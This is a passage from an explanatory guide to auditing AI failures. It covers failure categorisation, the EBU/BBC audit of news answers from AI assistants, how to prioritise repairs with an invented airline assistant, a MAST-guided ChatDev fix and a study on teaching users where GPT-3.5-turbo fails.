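| Unclear cases | Dropping them or forcing them into a category can change the rate |
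| Individual labels and, where possible, the outputs | Others can recount the failures under their own definitions |

Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend most of these items and add some others. The sample shouldn't include outputs that the developers studied while building the system, because they have probably already fixed those errors. Ideally, the reviewers should be independent of the authors. A confusion matrix, which counts how often one reviewer chose category A when another chose B, shows which definitions reviewers mix up. A report should describe what ended up under "other", since some of those errors may belong in a new category. Studies of medical summaries can also follow the MEDAI-LLM-SUMM checklist.

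Auditors sometimes agree that a text contains an error but can't tell which category it belongs to. Suppose player A scored one point and player B scored two, and a model writes that player A scored two. The model got either the number or the name wrong, and the text doesn't show which. Auditors could count half an error in each category, count a full error in both, or use a fixed order of preference. Reporting such cases separately is safer because readers can see how many there are. In Beesetty's study, a fixed order of preference alone determined which failure ranked as the most common.

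Missing denominators can make a weak pattern look strong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, the paper that introduced MAST, compares successful and failed runs of two multi-agent systems. It suggests that information withholding is a critical bug because it appeared almost exclusively in failed runs. It appeared in 5.0% of failed runs for one system, 5.6% for the other, and no successful runs for either. The comparison gives no run counts, but its percentages fit 20 failed and 10 successful runs of the first system, and 18 failed and 12 successful runs of the second. If those counts are right, information withholding occurred in only two runs, one in each system. Both runs would have been failures 40% of the time even if information withholding were unrelated to success.

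### Releasing transcripts

Outsiders can redo an audit's arithmetic with only the labels, but they need the transcripts to check its judgements. Ma and colleagues were able to question about half of the Who&When labels they reviewed because they could read the transcripts.

Companies have good reasons to withhold transcripts. The airline's transcripts contain customers' names and travel plans. Benchmark transcripts can reveal answers that later models may learn in training, and transcripts from a commercial product may expose instructions that its developer wants to keep secret. To address these concerns, Kirgis and colleagues propose anonymisation and gated access, which lets independent evaluators read transcripts that the public can't. With those protections, they want developers to release transcripts by default whenever they publish a model or benchmark.

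Anonymisation works well for names, which the airline can replace with invented ones. But the airline has to keep the details that show a failure occurred. If it blacked out every amount in the gift-card conversation, nobody could see that the customer had agreed to $69 but paid $209.

Gated access keeps that evidence, but the public then has to trust the evaluators, and a company might choose sympathetic ones. The airline could reduce this risk by letting an outside body choose the evaluators. It could also publish its definitions, its counts and a few invented conversations that illustrate each category.

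Outsiders need an agent's transcripts to analyse its failures, even if they can measure how often it succeeds without them. Cemri and colleagues found that Manus, a commercial agent, completed 60% of their programming tasks, but had to leave it out of their failure data because they couldn't get its full transcripts.

Kirgis and colleagues also call for a public registry of each benchmark's known faults, which are scattered across papers, blogs and social media. A registry entry could often describe a broken task without revealing its answer.

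### The EBU and BBC news audit

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC audited how AI assistants answer questions about the news. For the EBU's report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", came from real searches.

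In total, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the shared questions without being told which assistant had written each one. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising, which means adding a point of view that the source doesn't contain. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader, and the other criteria used a similar threshold.

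The headline result was that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Including lesser issues, the figure was 81%. The published counts also allow a closer comparison of the assistants:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, rated separately from quotes | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
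| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the most answers with a significant issue but the fewest with a significant factual error. Most of its problems were with sourcing, such as giving no direct link to a source. Without Gemini, the overall rate of answers with a significant issue would have been about 34%.

An accurate answer with no links could count towards the 45%, so that figure doesn't measure how often AI misrepresents news content, which the EBU's summary page says it does "routinely". Among answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% misrepresented it through significant inaccuracies, which is a closer measure.

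The audit reports many of the items listed above, including the dates of the runs, the versions used, the rating scale, and counts for each assistant and criterion, with "don't know" ratings included. The dates matter because the results describe assistants that have since changed. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o during the test in May and June 2025, but GPT-5 had replaced it by the time the audit came out in October.

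The organisers chose questions partly because many of the broadcasters had covered the topics, so the questions weren't a random sample of what people ask about the news. 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. A different mix of questions could have produced a very different headline figure.

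The test conditions also differed from normal use. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites lifted the blocks. These conditions helped the broadcasters see how assistants treat their work, but they make the sourcing results a poorer guide to what users normally see.

The methodology doesn't mention having two journalists rate the same answer independently, so readers can't tell how consistently the journalists applied the word "significant". The journalists received shared definitions and examples, but one newsroom may still have been stricter than another. That would affect comparisons between languages more than between assistants, because every newsroom judged all four assistants.

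It would also make the headline figure of 45% less precise. If the 2,709 ratings were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. If differences between newsrooms accounted for just 5% of the variation in ratings, the margin would be about 5 points.

Project teams checked that every significant issue was properly supported and correctly classified. The methodology doesn't describe a similar search for missed issues in answers that journalists had rated highly, so the checks were more likely to lower the rate of significant issues than to raise it. But the journalists may have had an interest in finding issues, because their employers compete with assistants for audiences and they were judging how assistants had used their employers' work. Hiding the assistants' names doesn't remove that interest. A second rating of a random sample by people outside the broadcasters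 would show whether it affected the results.

The BBC had done a similar audit six months earlier, so its results can be compared over time. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% (of 362 answers) to 37% (of 237). Assuming the ratings are independent, the 95% confidence interval for this drop is about 6 to 22 percentage points. The share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

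Even the clearer improvement is hard to attribute to the assistants. The organisers had to choose the later questions further in advance, so they probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants. The earlier audit had also used paid versions of some assistants, which might have made any improvement in the free versions harder to detect. The comparison also does not show that the first audit led developers to change anything, since they update their assistants regularly anyway.

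### Deciding what to fix

The EBU followed its audit with a toolkit that sorts the problems into categories for developers to work on. With such a list, a developer still needs to decide where to start.

Suppose the airline's assistant misquotes bag fees in 120 conversations a month, costing each customer $20, and falsely promises refunds in 12, costing each customer $320. The false refund promises are a tenth as common but cost customers more in total, $3,840 a month compared with $2,400.

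The order can change once the airline considers how much each repair would save. If a forced price lookup would prevent 90% of the bag-fee losses and the best available refund fix would prevent only half of the refund losses, the lookup would save $2,160 and the refund fix $1,920. Some failures should come first whatever the totals, such as sending one customer's refund to another customer's card, because the underlying fault could become much more expensive.

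Developers can also decide which requests to keep away from the model. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for choosing which weaknesses to teach users about:

coverage = failures in the group / all failures

error ratio = failures in the group / successes in the group

Suppose that 40 of the airline's estimated 410 failures occur in 60 conversations about basic economy refunds, and 100 occur in 900 conversations about baggage. Refunds have a coverage of 10% and an error ratio of 2, while baggage has a coverage of 24% and an error ratio of 0.125. If the assistant passed refund questions to staff, they would handle 60 conversations and avoid up to 40 failures. For baggage, they would have to handle 900 conversations to avoid up to 100 failures, so the airline would do better to fix how the assistant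 handles baggage.

### A repair guided by MAST

Cemri and colleagues tested whether reading transcripts could improve ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company. They had noticed that the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive too early. They rewrote the agents' instructions so that only the senior agent could end a discussion. They also instructed the agents checking the work to look for unusual cases specific to each task.

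The paper's reported improvement of "+9.4%" is in percentage points. The success rate on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% (8 tasks) to 34.4% (11 tasks). A larger change, which had the agents repeat their work until the agent acting as chief technology officer accepted the reviews, up to a fixed limit, raised the rate to 40.6% (13 tasks). On HumanEval, an existing coding test, ChatDev's score rose from 89.6% to 90.3% with the first change and 91.5% with the second.

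Three extra tasks are weak evidence, because a language model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Even if the new instructions led the model to solve three tasks it had failed before and fail none it had solved, three changes would all go in the same direction 25% of the time by chance. Testing the old and new instructions on separate sets of tasks would require about 370 tasks per set for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Testing both on the same tasks would usually require fewer.

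The cause of the gain is also uncertain. The main text attributes it to clearer roles alone, but the appendix shows that the instructions for checking work changed at the same time. In the ChatDev runs that the paper divides into successes and failures, the automated annotator found no agent disobeying its role. It may have labeled early endings as premature termination instead, but it applied that label to only 5% of failed runs.

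A second test gave firmer evidence that repairs can work, though a repair may not help every model. Cemri and colleagues changed a maths-solving system and ran it six times on 200 problems. With GPT-4, adding a verification step to the prompt raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, but dividing the work among three specialised agents made no significant difference. With GPT-4o, each change raised accuracy from 84.25% to about 89%.

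The airline could learn more from its repairs by making one change at a time and running the old and new versions on fresh conversations. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest building a test set around the suspected cause of an error, so a team fixing errors about bag fees would write many requests that require a fee lookup. Reviewers should also count other failures, because an assistant that looks up every price may stop misquoting fees but start abandoning conversations whenever the lookup fails.

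### Teaching users where a model fails

When developers can't fix a failure quickly, they can warn users about it. In an earlier study, people were taught where GPT-3.5-turbo tended to fail on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects, but they and the model together didn't answer more questions correctly afterwards. Stringham and colleagues investigated why.

They found that the model did have weaknesses worth teaching, but the automated method used in the earlier study described such weaknesses imprecisely. They also thought the study had measured the wrong thing, because a person may correctly decide not to trust the model on a question and still not know the answer.

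So they asked 20 people to decide whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, taught them its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again about the same questions. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting when the model would fail. The results varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
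| Elementary maths | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Predictions improved in most subjects but got worse in four, where people seem to have matched questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. A vague failure category can therefore mislead users as well as reviewers, and an example of what doesn't belong in the category might help both.

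The share of correct predictions also rose from 0% to 63% on questions that matched none of the weaknesses in the lesson. Some of the overall gain may therefore have come from a change in how readily people used the model, and some from seeing the same questions twice. The study had no untaught group to separate these effects from those of the lesson. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because most of the crowd workers in a pilot had misunderstood the task or not taken it seriously.

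Warnings also need updating whenever the model changes. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo failed at least a third of the time in five skill areas, while GPT-4o did so in only one. Users who followed warnings based on GPT-3.5-turbo's failures would avoid using GPT-4o on problems it could usually solve.
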